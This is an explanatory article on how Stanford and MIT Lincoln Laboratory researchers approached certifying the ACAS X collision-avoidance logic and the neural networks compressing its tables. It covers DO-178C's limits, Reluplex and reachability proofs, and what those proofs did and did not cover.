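# The Stanford Center for AI Safety and the certification of machine learning in aircraft

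## How aircraft software is approved, and how the ACAS X table was accepted

Certification is the process by which an aviation authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), establishes that an aircraft and its equipment, including software, are safe enough to fly. The authorities' methods for checking software were developed for programs that people write line by line. They are poorly suited to neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numbers set by a training algorithm. Researchers at Stanford University have worked on this problem since about 2016, chiefly through collision avoidance systems, which detect another aircraft in the last minute or so before a possible collision and tell the pilot or the drone how to escape. They started from ACAS X, a family of these systems that contains no neural network. Regulators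 have already accepted the version for airliners.

The Stanford Center for AI Safety, part of the university's School of Engineering, is home to much of this research. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates its launch to 2018. An early, undated prospectus lists professors Clark Barrett, David Dill, Mykel Kochenderfer and Dorsa Sadigh as the Center's team. Barrett, who works on automated proof, and Kochenderfer, who works on decisions under uncertainty, now direct the Center with Grace Gao, who works on navigation. The Center's *Executive Overview* (2026) gives its mission as research, education and policy to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. Its research areas include certification frameworks for neural networks, language models and human oversight. Its sponsors include DARPA (the US defence research agency), the National Science Foundation, Ford, Siemens, IBM, GE Global Research, Open Philanthropy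 and the Future of Life Institute. Companies can join for $50,000 to $300,000 a year.

Kochenderfer began working on collision avoidance well before the Center existed. After a doctorate at Edinburgh in 2006, he joined MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research laboratory in Massachusetts. A seminar notice from the MIT Operations Research Center (2011) describes him as technical lead on the algorithms for the next generation of collision avoidance. He joined the Stanford faculty in 2013, according to a biography filed with the U.S. House of Representatives (2015). Much of the design of ACAS X is therefore Lincoln Laboratory's work. Research on the problem continued at Stanford with some of the same people. Robert Moss, for example, helped to develop and validate ACAS X at Lincoln before taking a Stanford doctorate under Kochenderfer, according to the programme of the Stanford Center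 for AI Safety's *SAFE Annual Meeting 2026*.

### DO-178C, and why it does not fit a neural network

The standard for airborne software is DO-178C. RTCA, a US standards organisation, published the first DO-178 in 1981 and the current version in 2011, according to its *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. The law does not require anyone to use it. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls it "an acceptable means" of compliance and allows others. The European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), also accepts DO-178C and allows alternatives that ensure an equivalent level of software safety. But a company that chooses DO-178C must satisfy every objective that the standard attaches to its software's level.

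The design assurance level of a piece of software is based on a safety assessment of the whole system and depends on how bad a failure of the software would be. Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic. Levels B, C and D cover hazardous, major and minor failures, and Level E covers software with no effect on safety. At higher levels, more objectives apply, and someone other than the developer must do more of the checking.

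Many of the objectives concern traceability. Engineers write high-level requirements for what the software must do, then refine them into low-level requirements from which a programmer can write code. They also record which lines of code implement each requirement and which tests exercise it. An inspector can use this record to find the code for a given requirement or the requirement that a given line implements.

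Engineers use structural coverage to check the tests themselves. They run the tests derived from the requirements and measure how much of the code runs. Statement coverage counts the lines that ran. Decision coverage requires every branching point to go both ways. Modified condition/decision coverage, which is mandatory at Level A, requires evidence that each condition inside a branching point can change the outcome by itself. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the program contains an unintended function.

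A toy program shows why this works for ordinary code and fails for a network. Its one input, x, is +1 when the intruder (the other aircraft) is on the right and −1 when it is on the left. A hand-written version has one branch: if x is positive, turn left; otherwise, turn right. Suppose the programmer mistypes the second half, so the program turns left in both cases. A test with the intruder on the right passes, but the coverage report shows that the second half never ran. An engineer then adds the missing test and finds the mistake.

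A very small network could take its place. It computes a score for each turn, left = x + b and right = −x, then loops through the two scores and keeps the larger. The correct value of b is 0, but suppose training sets it to 3. With the intruder on the right (x = 1), the scores are 4 and −1, and the aircraft correctly turns left. With the intruder on the left (x = −1), the scores are 2 and 1, and the aircraft again turns left, towards the intruder. The first test alone runs every line and produces both outcomes of the comparison in the loop, since 4 is larger than the empty starting value and −1 is not larger than 4. Coverage is therefore 100 per cent after one test. Because coverage measures only which code has run, and the fault is in the value of b, nothing in the report prompts an engineer to test the other side.

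Real networks have thousands or millions of such numbers, called weights, and have the same problem. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, cite an experiment in which a single randomly picked input exercised all of a network's code. They also consider traceability unachievable, because nobody can say which requirement a given weight implements. DO-178C has a category called the "parameter data item" for data that engineers load alongside the code, such as configuration tables. If weights are treated this way, the standard requires verification of all the behaviour that results from them, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large network. They find a workable approach only for Level D, where the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply.

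### From the rules of TCAS to an optimised table

ACAS X also relies on a large set of numbers that no programmer wrote, which makes its acceptance instructive. Its predecessor, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), uses hand-written rules. TCAS became compulsory on large aircraft in the United States after two mid-air collisions over California, at San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review by six researchers from Stanford and Lincoln Laboratory, describes how its rules work. TCAS projects the paths of its own aircraft and the intruder forward at constant velocity. If the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance fall below certain thresholds, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, each beginning after a five-second delay for the pilot to react, and chooses the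 direction that gives more vertical separation. It then tries the advisories in that direction, from mild ones such as "do not climb" to strong ones such as a descent at 2,500 ft per minute, and issues the mildest that achieves the required separation.

Many further rules surround this core, covering uncertain tracks and the strengthening, weakening or reversal of an advisory. These rules interact, so a small change to one can shift the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways engineers struggle to predict. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, add that the logic is hard to adapt to new surveillance sources. Pilots in busy airspace also got too many nuisance alerts. The projections also assume that people act as expected. Katz and colleagues count this assumption as a factor in the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany,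 where one crew followed the air traffic controller's instruction against its TCAS advisory.

In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, a Lincoln Laboratory report for the FAA, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) took a different approach, in which engineers would describe how encounters unfold and how bad each outcome is, and a computer would work out the logic. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that noisy sensors and unpredictable pilots make the problem hard, and the new method treats both as probabilities. The ACAS X family, which grew from this idea, has four members: ACAS Xa for large crewed aircraft, Xu for large drones, sXu for small drones and Xr for rotorcraft.

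The mathematical description is a Markov decision process, a model in which each decision, together with chance, determines the next state. For vertical manoeuvres, a state in ACAS X consists of the relative altitude of the two aircraft, the vertical rate of each, the previous advisory, and the time τ until they lose horizontal separation. For turns, it consists of range, bearing, relative heading, the two speeds, the previous advisory, and the time until they lose vertical separation. Using τ to summarise everything outside the logic's control keeps the number of variables down. With ten values per variable, five variables give 100,000 states and seven give ten million.

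The process also needs a list of actions (here the advisories, including no advisory), transition probabilities and penalties. The transition probabilities are the chances of each next state, given the present state and advisory. In ACAS X, they are based on a model in which the intruder's acceleration is random, following a bell curve centred on zero, and the pilot responds after a random delay. A collision state carries a large penalty. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small one, to discourage needless alerts.

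Dynamic programming then computes the best advisory for every state. It begins at τ = 0, where the outcome is known, and works backwards in time with the rule

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the score for giving advisory a in state s. R is the immediate reward, with penalties counted as negative rewards. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ is the next state. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the advisories a′ available in each.

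To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a collision scores −1,000 and an advisory scores −1. One step before closest approach, when the aircraft are almost level with each other, giving no advisory leaves a 30 per cent chance of collision and "climb" leaves 5 per cent. Their scores are −300 and −51, so "climb" is the better choice and the state's score is −51. One step earlier, suppose doing nothing has a 1 per cent chance of leading to that state and otherwise leads to safety. Doing nothing then scores −0.51. An immediate climb would remove the risk entirely but scores −1 for the advisory, so it is better to wait. Katz and colleagues point out the same preference for waiting in a simplified example with three actions, when an intruder at nearly the same altitude is still some way off and could end up above or below. They also point out a region very close to the intruder where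 the logic gives no advisory because no manoeuvre would help.

The computer stores a score for every combination of state and advisory in a list called the logic table. In flight, the system can never determine its exact state because its sensors are imperfect. Instead, it estimates a set of possible states and their probabilities, weights the scores by those probabilities, interpolates between neighbouring entries, and selects the advisory with the best result. Designers can add penalties at this stage for things that the model leaves out. One penalty suppresses descend advisories near the ground. Another keeps two equipped aircraft from choosing the same direction. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends a message such as "do not climb", and the other aircraft's system applies a large penalty to climbing.

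This arrangement also benefits manufacturers. Under TCAS they had to turn a complicated set of rules into code. With ACAS X they program the lookup and load the table, and they change the logic by loading a new table. The drawback is that storage grows with the number of states and advisories, which later led Kochenderfer's group to compress the tables into neural networks.

### How regulators came to accept ACAS Xa

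An optimised table is only as good as the model behind it, so the designers had to test it against something closer to real traffic. Their main yardstick was the near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. Fewer than one NMAC in ten would be an actual collision, by the estimate that Katz and colleagues give, but simulators can count NMACs without knowing the shape of either aircraft. The safety of a system then comes down to its risk ratio:

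risk ratio = probability of an NMAC with the system ÷ probability of an NMAC without it

A risk ratio of 1 means that the system does not reduce collision risk, and lower is better. In earlier simulations, TCAS cut collision risk by an estimated factor of about 8 when one aircraft carried it (a risk ratio of roughly 0.13) and about 62 when both did and both crews responded (roughly 0.016).

To estimate such numbers, researchers built encounter models from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. An encounter model is a statistical description of how aircraft behave near one another, including how the variables are related (for instance, aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster). A simulator draws artificial encounters from the model, runs each one, and counts the NMACs. Because NMACs are rare, researchers often draw dangerous encounters more frequently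 than they occur in reality and correct for this afterwards. The resulting estimates depend on the model. In *The Evolution of Safety* (2025), an interview for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Kochenderfer said that simulations in general help to build a safety case but give no hard guarantee that the model did not miss something.

ACAS X also had to combine a low risk ratio with few unnecessary alerts. A system that alerted at every passing aircraft might score well on safety, but pilots would soon stop trusting it. The team spent 15 months tuning ACAS X by simulating a version, adjusting the logic by hand or with an optimiser, and simulating again. The balance between safety and unnecessary alerts had to satisfy the FAA, the European air traffic research programme SESAR, potential vendors and pilot associations.

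The team also flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight-test campaigns during development, using geometries that kept the aircraft safely apart throughout. That is far too few encounters to measure a rare event, and Katz and colleagues do not present them as proof of safety. The team used the flights to check the simulators against reality and to get pilots' views on the alerts, and the flights also exposed several performance problems. In a later operational evaluation, ACAS Xa flew across the United States for nine months in unscripted traffic. This led to changes in the software that tracks other aircraft and in the logic for traffic alerts, the milder warnings that precede an advisory.

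While this went on, the designers reported regularly to committees at RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. These committees work by consensus, and their members include regulators, avionics and airframe manufacturers, aircraft operators, system designers, and the unions of pilots and air traffic controllers. Other organisations often evaluate a proposed system independently, and the committees discuss those results too. The committees then produce a document of minimum operational performance standards (MOPS), which for ACAS X contains the logic itself as code in the programming language Julia. EUROCAE published the European edition in 2018 as *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality* (Xo is a variant for special operations), and RTCA publishes the American edition as DO-385A.

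The FAA then issued a Technical Standard Order, TSO-C219, which sets out what manufacturers' units must do to gain approval and took effect on 28 February 2020. Such an order accepts a design in principle, but each manufacturer still has to get its own unit approved and show that the installation is airworthy on a given type of aircraft. An undated FAA briefing, written after the agency stopped taking new TCAS II applications in March 2022, reported that nobody had yet applied for or received certification under the new order.

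That order came ten years after the 2010 report, and no other engagement between Kochenderfer's circle and a regulator has lasted as long. The FAA paid for the work. Katz and colleagues credit Neal Suchy, the agency's collision avoidance programme manager, with funding all four variants and pressing for international rules that would let airlines use them. The *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* acknowledges FAA staff alongside Kochenderfer, other Lincoln Laboratory researchers and outside contractors. The FAA had therefore commissioned the design and helped shape it over a decade before approving it, a history that a company bringing it a finished neural network would not have.

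The table the FAA accepted was also easier to examine than a neural network. It does not change in flight, and each entry belongs to one state and one advisory. An engineer can therefore look up which advisory the logic ranks highest in a given encounter and compare the result with neighboring entries. A trained network can also stay fixed in flight, but it has no entries to look up, and each of its weights affects the advisory in many states.

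Katz and colleagues, several of whom worked on ACAS X, call the move from explicit rules to a table of costs a "significant step forward in the regulatory acceptance of more complex decision-making systems". They write that systems with machine learning, including neural networks, will still need new regulatory processes that take account of the wider system around the learned part. They offer the experience with ACAS X as inspiration for those processes.

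## 2016 to 2019: Replacing the table with neural networks and proving encounters safe

Researchers began using neural networks in ACAS X to reduce the storage it needed. For ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, dynamic programming produced a table of scores for turn advisories that filled hundreds of gigabytes. The designers made the table 180 times smaller by removing states in areas where the scores varied smoothly, but it still held 600 million numbers and took up more than 2 GB. A modern computer can easily hold that much, but the designers wanted logic that would run on older units because certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) put the target at less than 120 MB in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

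Kyle Julian, then a Stanford doctoral student, had first proposed replacing the table with a neural network in 2016, with Kochenderfer and others. Simpler methods did badly; decision trees of up to 100 MB gave a different best advisory from the table in more than 6 per cent of states. A network with about 600,000 weights did so in 2 per cent of states and needed 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the table's size.

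### Training the network to keep the advisory

The network takes the variables that describe an encounter and computes a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. In many states the best two advisories have almost the same score, so a tiny error can swap them. The usual training method, which minimises the squared difference between the network's scores and the table's, does not prevent such swaps. Training the network to output only the best advisory would not work either, because ACAS X has to average the scores over the possible states when the true state is uncertain.

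Julian and his colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which punishes an error more heavily if it could change the chosen advisory. In the version they used in 2019, e is the network's score minus the table's, N is the number of advisories, and the penalty is:

- e², if the network scores the best advisory too high or another advisory too low
- 40(e² + |e|), if it scores another advisory too high
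- 40(N − 1)(e² + |e|), if it scores the best advisory too low

Suppose the table gives "strong left" a score of −10 and "weak left" −11, so "strong left" is best. One network estimates −9 and −12, and a second estimates −11 and −10. Both are wrong by 1 on each score, so plain squared error gives both a penalty of 2, but the second network would issue the wrong advisory. With five advisories, the asymmetric loss still gives the first network a penalty of 2 but gives the second a penalty of 320 + 80 = 400. In the 2018 experiments, networks trained with plain squared error matched the table's turn advisories 72 to 74 per cent of the time. An earlier form of the asymmetric loss raised this to 90 to 94 per cent.

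The single large network was 50 times slower than looking up the table. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until loss of vertical separation, which were slightly faster than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the small networks at first allowed 18.5 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per 100,000, compared with 14.7 for the table. This was partly because a penalty in the table made scores jump abruptly, and networks reproduce such jumps poorly. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and applied it to the networks' output instead. They also trained the networks to match the advisories that the table gives once in-flight penalties are included. The rate fell to 14.5, close enough to the table's that the two are best regarded as equal, although the networks reversed the direction of their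 advisories slightly more often.

### Reluplex and its ten properties

Even ten million simulations leave some encounters untested, and a network could behave unexpectedly in any of them. Ruling this out requires a proof that covers every input in a region.

The networks' structure makes this possible but hard. Each hidden unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which adds up weighted values from the previous layer and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Fixing which units output zero reduces the network to linear equations, which a standard algorithm called the simplex method can handle. But each of the 45 prototype networks has 300 units, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations to consider.

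*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that searches a region of inputs for one that violates a stated property. The program lets units temporarily hold values that break the ReLU rule, then repairs them. It avoids most case splits by dividing the problem in two only when the same unit keeps needing repair. If no violating input exists, the property holds throughout the region. The team included Barrett, Dill and Kochenderfer, three of the four professors listed in the Center's early prospectus. They thanked Neal Suchy, the FAA's collision avoidance manager, for comments and support.

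They checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu prototypes. One concerned a fast head-on encounter with the intruder 1,500 to 1,800 ft away, in which a network should never advise "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested. It also proved, for one network, that a nearby intruder approaching from the left always produces "strong right". Other results were less tidy:

- One network was supposed either to continue a "weak left" or to end the alert when vertical separation was large. Reluplex found an input where it did neither, and the team planned to retrain it.
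- A check that another network never advises a strong turn at large vertical separation ran out of time.
- For a distant, slow intruder, "clear of conflict" was never supposed to be the worst-scoring advisory. This failed on 35 of 36 networks, and the team then decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks favour repeating their previous advisory.

An inspector would want a good reason for relaxing a requirement after the software had failed it. Reluplex also uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues say their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee a correct answer.

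Even a flawless check of this kind covers only one advisory at one moment. During an encounter, the system issues a new advisory every second, and each one changes where the aircraft will be when the next is issued. Julian and Kochenderfer, who had also co-written the Reluplex paper, call its properties "only sanity checks" in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). The properties should hold, but proving them does not show that the aircraft stay apart.

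*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019), written with two researchers at the University of Michigan, accounted for the aircraft's motion by working out in advance which advisories leave an escape open. The team called an advisory "safeable" if it avoids a collision or if a stronger or opposite advisory a second later still could. A network that always picks a safeable advisory when there is one will avoid every intruder that starts in a safeable position. The team used Reluplex to look for exceptions in networks that give climb and descend advisories. About 9 per cent of 42,032 searches found one, most often a "clear of conflict" where the network should have alerted. The team's simplified region boundaries made the unsafe areas slightly too large, so some exceptions may be harmless,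 but the searches did not prove the networks safe.

### Following every possible encounter

The later method, reachability analysis, computes all the states the aircraft could reach by following the network's advisories and checks whether any of them is an NMAC. A network can therefore pass even if it gives a poor advisory, as long as later advisories always correct it.

Parts of ACAS X were still in development and not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer tested the method on two open-source imitations. VerticalCAS gives climb and descend advisories and is loosely based on an early version of ACAS Xa. HorizontalCAS gives turn advisories and is loosely based on an early version of ACAS Xu. The researchers computed a table for each and trained networks to replace it. Neither is a real product, so a proof about either one does not directly apply to the systems that aircraft will carry.

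The method works as follows for VerticalCAS:

1. Divide the possible states into small boxes, or cells. Each cell covers a range of relative altitudes, a range of climb rates for the ownship (the aircraft carrying the system) and one second of the countdown to loss of horizontal separation. There are 653,600 cells, with the smallest near the intruder's altitude.
2. For each cell, find every advisory that the network could give anywhere inside it.
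3. Mark as reachable all the cells in which an encounter could begin.
4. For each reachable cell and each of its possible advisories, compute where the aircraft could be one second later, given limits on how hard the pilot accelerates. Mark every cell that this region touches.
5. Repeat step 4 until an NMAC cell is marked or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

Suppose a level intruder is 300 to 310 ft above the ownship, which is climbing at 0 to 1 ft/s, and the network's only possible advisory in this cell is to descend. The method assumes that the pilot then accelerates downwards at 12.2 ft/s². In one second, this acceleration moves the ownship down by half of 12.2, or 6.1 ft, compared with where its initial climb would have taken it. The new gap is therefore

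- at least 300 − 1 + 6.1 = 305.1 ft, if the ownship began 300 ft below and was climbing at 1 ft/s
- at most 310 − 0 + 6.1 = 316.1 ft, if it began 310 ft below and was level

Its vertical speed is now between −12.2 and −11.2 ft/s. If the cells here are 10 ft tall, the region touches the cells from 300 to 310 ft and from 310 to 320 ft, and the method marks both in full. It now counts a gap of 301 ft as reachable, although the aircraft cannot get there in this step. The result is therefore an over-approximation, a set that contains every state that can occur and possibly others. If the set contains no NMAC, the aircraft are safe under the stated assumptions. An NMAC in the set may be a real danger or may come from the extra states.

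Step 2 takes most of the computing time. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) presents an earlier version of the method, which used Reluplex and needed 175 hours of processor time for 32.8 million checks. Later that year, Julian and Kochenderfer switched to ReluVal, a tool from Columbia University, and completed 52.5 million checks on slightly larger networks in 5.5 hours.

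*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) describes how ReluVal gains this speed. ReluVal takes a whole range of inputs and computes the range of possible outputs. Treating each unit's range separately gives output ranges that are far too wide. If one unit computes 2x and another −x, with x between 0 and 1, adding their ranges gives −1 to 2, but the sum is x, which lies between 0 and 1. ReluVal finds the narrower range by keeping the formulas as far through the network as it can. If the output range is still too wide, it cuts the input range in half. On the ACAS Xu properties and a few others, it was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex.

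### What the proofs covered

The nine VerticalCAS networks take up 103 KB, against 1.22 GB for the table, and give the same advisory as the table 94.9 per cent of the time. The networks handle only an intruder in level flight, while the table covers 39 intruder climb rates. The part of the table for level flight would take about 31 MB, so the like-for-like reduction is about 300 times rather than 12,000.

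Julian and Kochenderfer began with every state 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. At each step they added intruders that might appear from far above or below. When the countdown reached zero, the smallest possible vertical gap was 390 ft, well above the 100 ft threshold for an NMAC. They continued past zero because an intruder could be flying alongside at the same speed. After another 29 seconds the set of possible states stopped changing, so the proof covers all future time.

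Real pilots do not all accelerate at exactly 12.2 ft/s², so the researchers loosened the limits. With 3 ft/s² of leeway in either direction, the smallest gap at zero fell to 200 ft. With 5 ft/s² it was 101 ft, which passes by 1 ft, and with 6 ft/s² it was 12 ft and the proof failed. The limits also apply when there is no advisory. The original table then allows for acceleration of up to 10.7 ft/s² in either direction, but the proof allows only 3 ft/s² plus the leeway, or 8 ft/s² at most. Julian and Kochenderfer explain that the table weighs unlikely events by their probability, whereas reachability analysis counts any possible NMAC as a failure, so it needs tighter assumptions. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) later gave probabilistic guarantees instead, using networks based on VerticalCAS.

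HorizontalCAS was harder to verify. Its 40 networks replaced a 40.6 MB table with 442 KB and agreed with the table 97.9 per cent of the time. To keep the over-approximation manageable, the researchers retrained the networks to take the intruder's position as distances ahead and to the side, instead of range and bearing. They also fixed the speeds at 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder. The analysis still needed 74 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. It proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 ft apart, about twice the 500 ft limit, provided that the ownship turns at exactly the advised rate and the intruder flies straight.

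This proof failed when the researchers loosened the turn rates slightly. They then lowered the penalty for alerting, recomputed the table and trained new networks, which they could prove safe with a leeway of 0.2 degrees per second. The new networks also alert more often. Unnecessary alerts were one of the main complaints against TCAS, so pilots and airlines may be less willing to accept a network that is easier to prove safe.

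### Slow pilots, noisy sensors and fast intruders

In VerticalCAS, near midair collisions (NMACs) became reachable when the pilot could take up to three seconds to respond. Suppose the intruder is slightly above and the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. The ownship climbs through the intruder's altitude, and the network switches its advice to a climb. By then the pilot has begun to descend, and the cycle starts again. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule outside the network that blocks a second reversal, and the proof then succeeded.

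In HorizontalCAS, sensor error caused a similar problem that the researchers did not solve. With position errors of up to 5 per cent of the range, the ReluVal checks took about a hundred times longer and could not verify safety. In many cells the network might advise either "strong left" or "strong right", so the analysis had to allow for endless switching between them. The researchers suggest heavier penalties for reversals or a block like the one in VerticalCAS, but they report no proof with either. They also could not verify safety against an intruder as fast as the ownship, because an intruder that can match the ownship's manoeuvres can chase it into an NMAC whatever the network advises.

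In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer checked larger VerticalCAS networks that these proofs had not covered. They checked the networks against level intruders and excluded "clear of conflict" advisories. The networks were safe when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend" but unsafe after each of the six stronger advisories. In one case, a network reversed its advisory from a climb to a descent and caused an NMAC six seconds later.

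In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analyzed the 45 prototype networks that Reluplex had checked. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the network's advice and an intruder flying straight, then worked backwards from collisions to look for encounters that could lead to them. They usually found such an encounter in under a minute. In the most worrying case, the ownship was already moving clear of a faster intruder behind it, and the network turned it back into the intruder's path. Random simulation is a poor way to find such cases, averaging 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million runs when the aircraft began at different altitudes.

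Bak and Tran also tried rounding the inputs before they reach the network, so that it receives only a limited number of different inputs and behaves like a large table again. They could then attempt a proof by running the network on the rounded inputs. With the speeds fixed at 200 and 185 ft/s, as in the HorizontalCAS proof, they proved the rounded system safe in about a minute. They also proved it safe for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s against intruders of any speed up to 1,200 ft/s. But with the ownship at 964 ft/s, they found a collision in the original networks.

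## 2020 to 2026: The ACAS sXu networks, what was proved and what was not

VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS were only imitations, so researchers next tried the same methods on networks for ACAS sXu, a system that drones might actually carry. This version for small drones steers them away from crewed aircraft and larger drones, and it has to run on hardware with little memory. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed it with the FAA, the research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, according to R&D World's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*. The first test flights took place at Griffiss Airport in Rome, New York, and Unmanned Systems Technology's *UAS Airborne Collision Avoidance System Successfully Tested* (2018) lists GE's research laboratory among the participants.

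*Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020) describes how Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to replace one of the system's tables and tried to prove the networks safe. Five of the seven authors, including Barrett and Kochenderfer, were at Stanford, and the other two were at GE Global Research. The Stanford Center for AI Safety paid for part of the work.

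### Fifty small networks

ACAS sXu has separate tables for vertical and horizontal manoeuvres. Irfan and colleagues used an early prototype of the horizontal table. The table allows 20 values for the range to the intruder, 41 each for its bearing and relative heading, 6 for the ownship's speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 10 for the time until loss of vertical separation and 5 for the previous advisory. These combine to give 121 million states. With five scores for each state, the table takes up about 2 GB.

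The researchers trained 50 networks, one for each combination of time and previous advisory. Each has five hidden layers of 30 units and holds about 4,000 numbers. Together they take up 792 kB, about 2,600 times less than the table, and they give the same advisory as the table in 94.4 per cent of states. They give a different one in the remaining states, which number nearly seven million. Many of these may be near-ties where either advisory would do, but the percentage doesn't show whether they are.

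### Testing local robustness with Marabou

A network can also agree with the table at a stored state and depart from it a few feet away. Local robustness rules this out. A network is locally robust around an input x if it gives the same advisory for every input x′ within some small distance r:

if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r, then advisory(x′) = advisory(x)

Checking this around every stored state would be slow, since each network has more than 810,000 training points. It would also produce false alarms, because an advisory has to change somewhere and states near such a boundary should fail the test. Irfan and colleagues dealt with both problems by testing whole regions:

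1. Group neighbouring states for which the table gives the same advisory.
2. Cover each group with boxes that contain only states from that group. The gaps between boxes, where the advisory changes, stay out of the test.
3. For each box, use Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to search for any input that makes the network prefer a different advisory.
4. If Marabou finds one, cut the box into four and test each piece. Stop when a piece spans 5 per cent of each variable's full range, and count it as not robust if it still fails.

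Suppose a box fails and is cut into quarters, three of which pass. The fourth fails and is cut into quarters again, and three of those pass. If the last piece is too small to cut again, the box is counted as 1 − 1/16, or 93.75 per cent, robust. This count is cautious because a single bad input is enough for the whole last piece to be counted as not robust.

The team tested 36,375 boxes, about 1 per cent of the total, from 45 networks. (The other five cover cases where the loss of vertical separation is so far off that the table always gives "clear of conflict", so a constant could replace them.) The median network was robust in 99.66 per cent of the tested volume. Of the 45, 41 scored above 95 per cent, three scored between 80 and 95 per cent, and one scored 67.03 per cent. Every network had some inputs that failed.

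The table uses the nearest stored state, so it gives one advisory throughout each box. The test therefore measures how well the networks follow the table between stored states. The high median probably overstates this, because disagreements are most likely near the boundaries that the boxes leave out. The boxes also miss some areas away from any boundary, which the researchers left for later work. A certification authority would presumably also want all the boxes tested. That would take a single four-thread machine about a year and a half at the 14-second average for the easier boxes, so it would be easily feasible on a computing cluster.

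### The separation proofs

Local robustness does not show that the aircraft stay apart, so Irfan and colleagues used the reachability analysis that Julian and Kochenderfer had used for HorizontalCAS, again with ReluVal. They fixed the ownship's speed at 186 ft/s and the intruder's at 142 ft/s. The analysis could not rule out an NMAC with 6.86 million cells, but with 34.6 million smaller cells it ruled one out, proving that the aircraft would be at least 1,000 ft apart horizontally when they lost vertical separation. The same analysis of the original table guaranteed only 781 ft.

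Both results assume that the ownship turns at exactly the modelled rate and the intruder flies straight. The researchers then allowed each aircraft's turn rate to vary by a small error in either direction. They also repeated the analysis for encounters that begin with both aircraft at the same altitude (coaltitude). The table below gives the smallest horizontal separation, in feet, that they could guarantee in each case, and the proof fails if it is under 500 ft.

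| Turn-rate error (°/s) | Network, any starting altitude | Table, any starting altitude | Network, coaltitude start | Table, coaltitude start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1,000 | 781 | 2,600.5 | 2,756.1 |
| 0.1 | 818.9 | 410 | 2,545.3 | 1,788.9 |
| 0.2 | 475 | 279.5 | 2,438.2 | 1,777.8 |
| 0.3 | – | – | 992.5 | 540.8 |
| 0.4 | – | – | 922.0 | 485.4 |
| 0.5 | – | – | 820.1 | 459.6 |

The table has the better figure in only one case, a coaltitude start with no turn-rate error. But it would be odd if a network trained to copy the table were safer than the table. Each figure is only a lower limit, and the over-approximation may be looser for the table than for the network. Irfan and colleagues conclude only that replacing the table does not seem to make the system less safe.

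For the same reason, the 475 ft result does not show that the network is unsafe at an error of 0.2° per second. A proof of safety might still succeed with a finer grid, as it did when the team increased the number of cells from 6.86 million to 34.6 million.

### Speeds and turns outside the proof

The table contains 72 combinations of ownship and intruder speed, and the proof covers one, in which the drone flies at about 110 knots and the intruder at about 84. A small drone will often meet intruders faster than itself, and the table allows for intruders at up to 1,200 ft/s (about 711 knots). Many of the collisions that Bak and Tran found in the related ACAS Xu prototypes involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. Irfan and colleagues note that their method would work for other speeds, but they report no results for them.

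The assumptions about turning are also narrow. Even with the largest error in the table above, the intruder turns at no more than 0.5° per second, so a full circle would take it 12 minutes. "Clear of conflict" normally leaves the drone free to manoeuvre, but in the model the drone flies straight, apart from the same small error.

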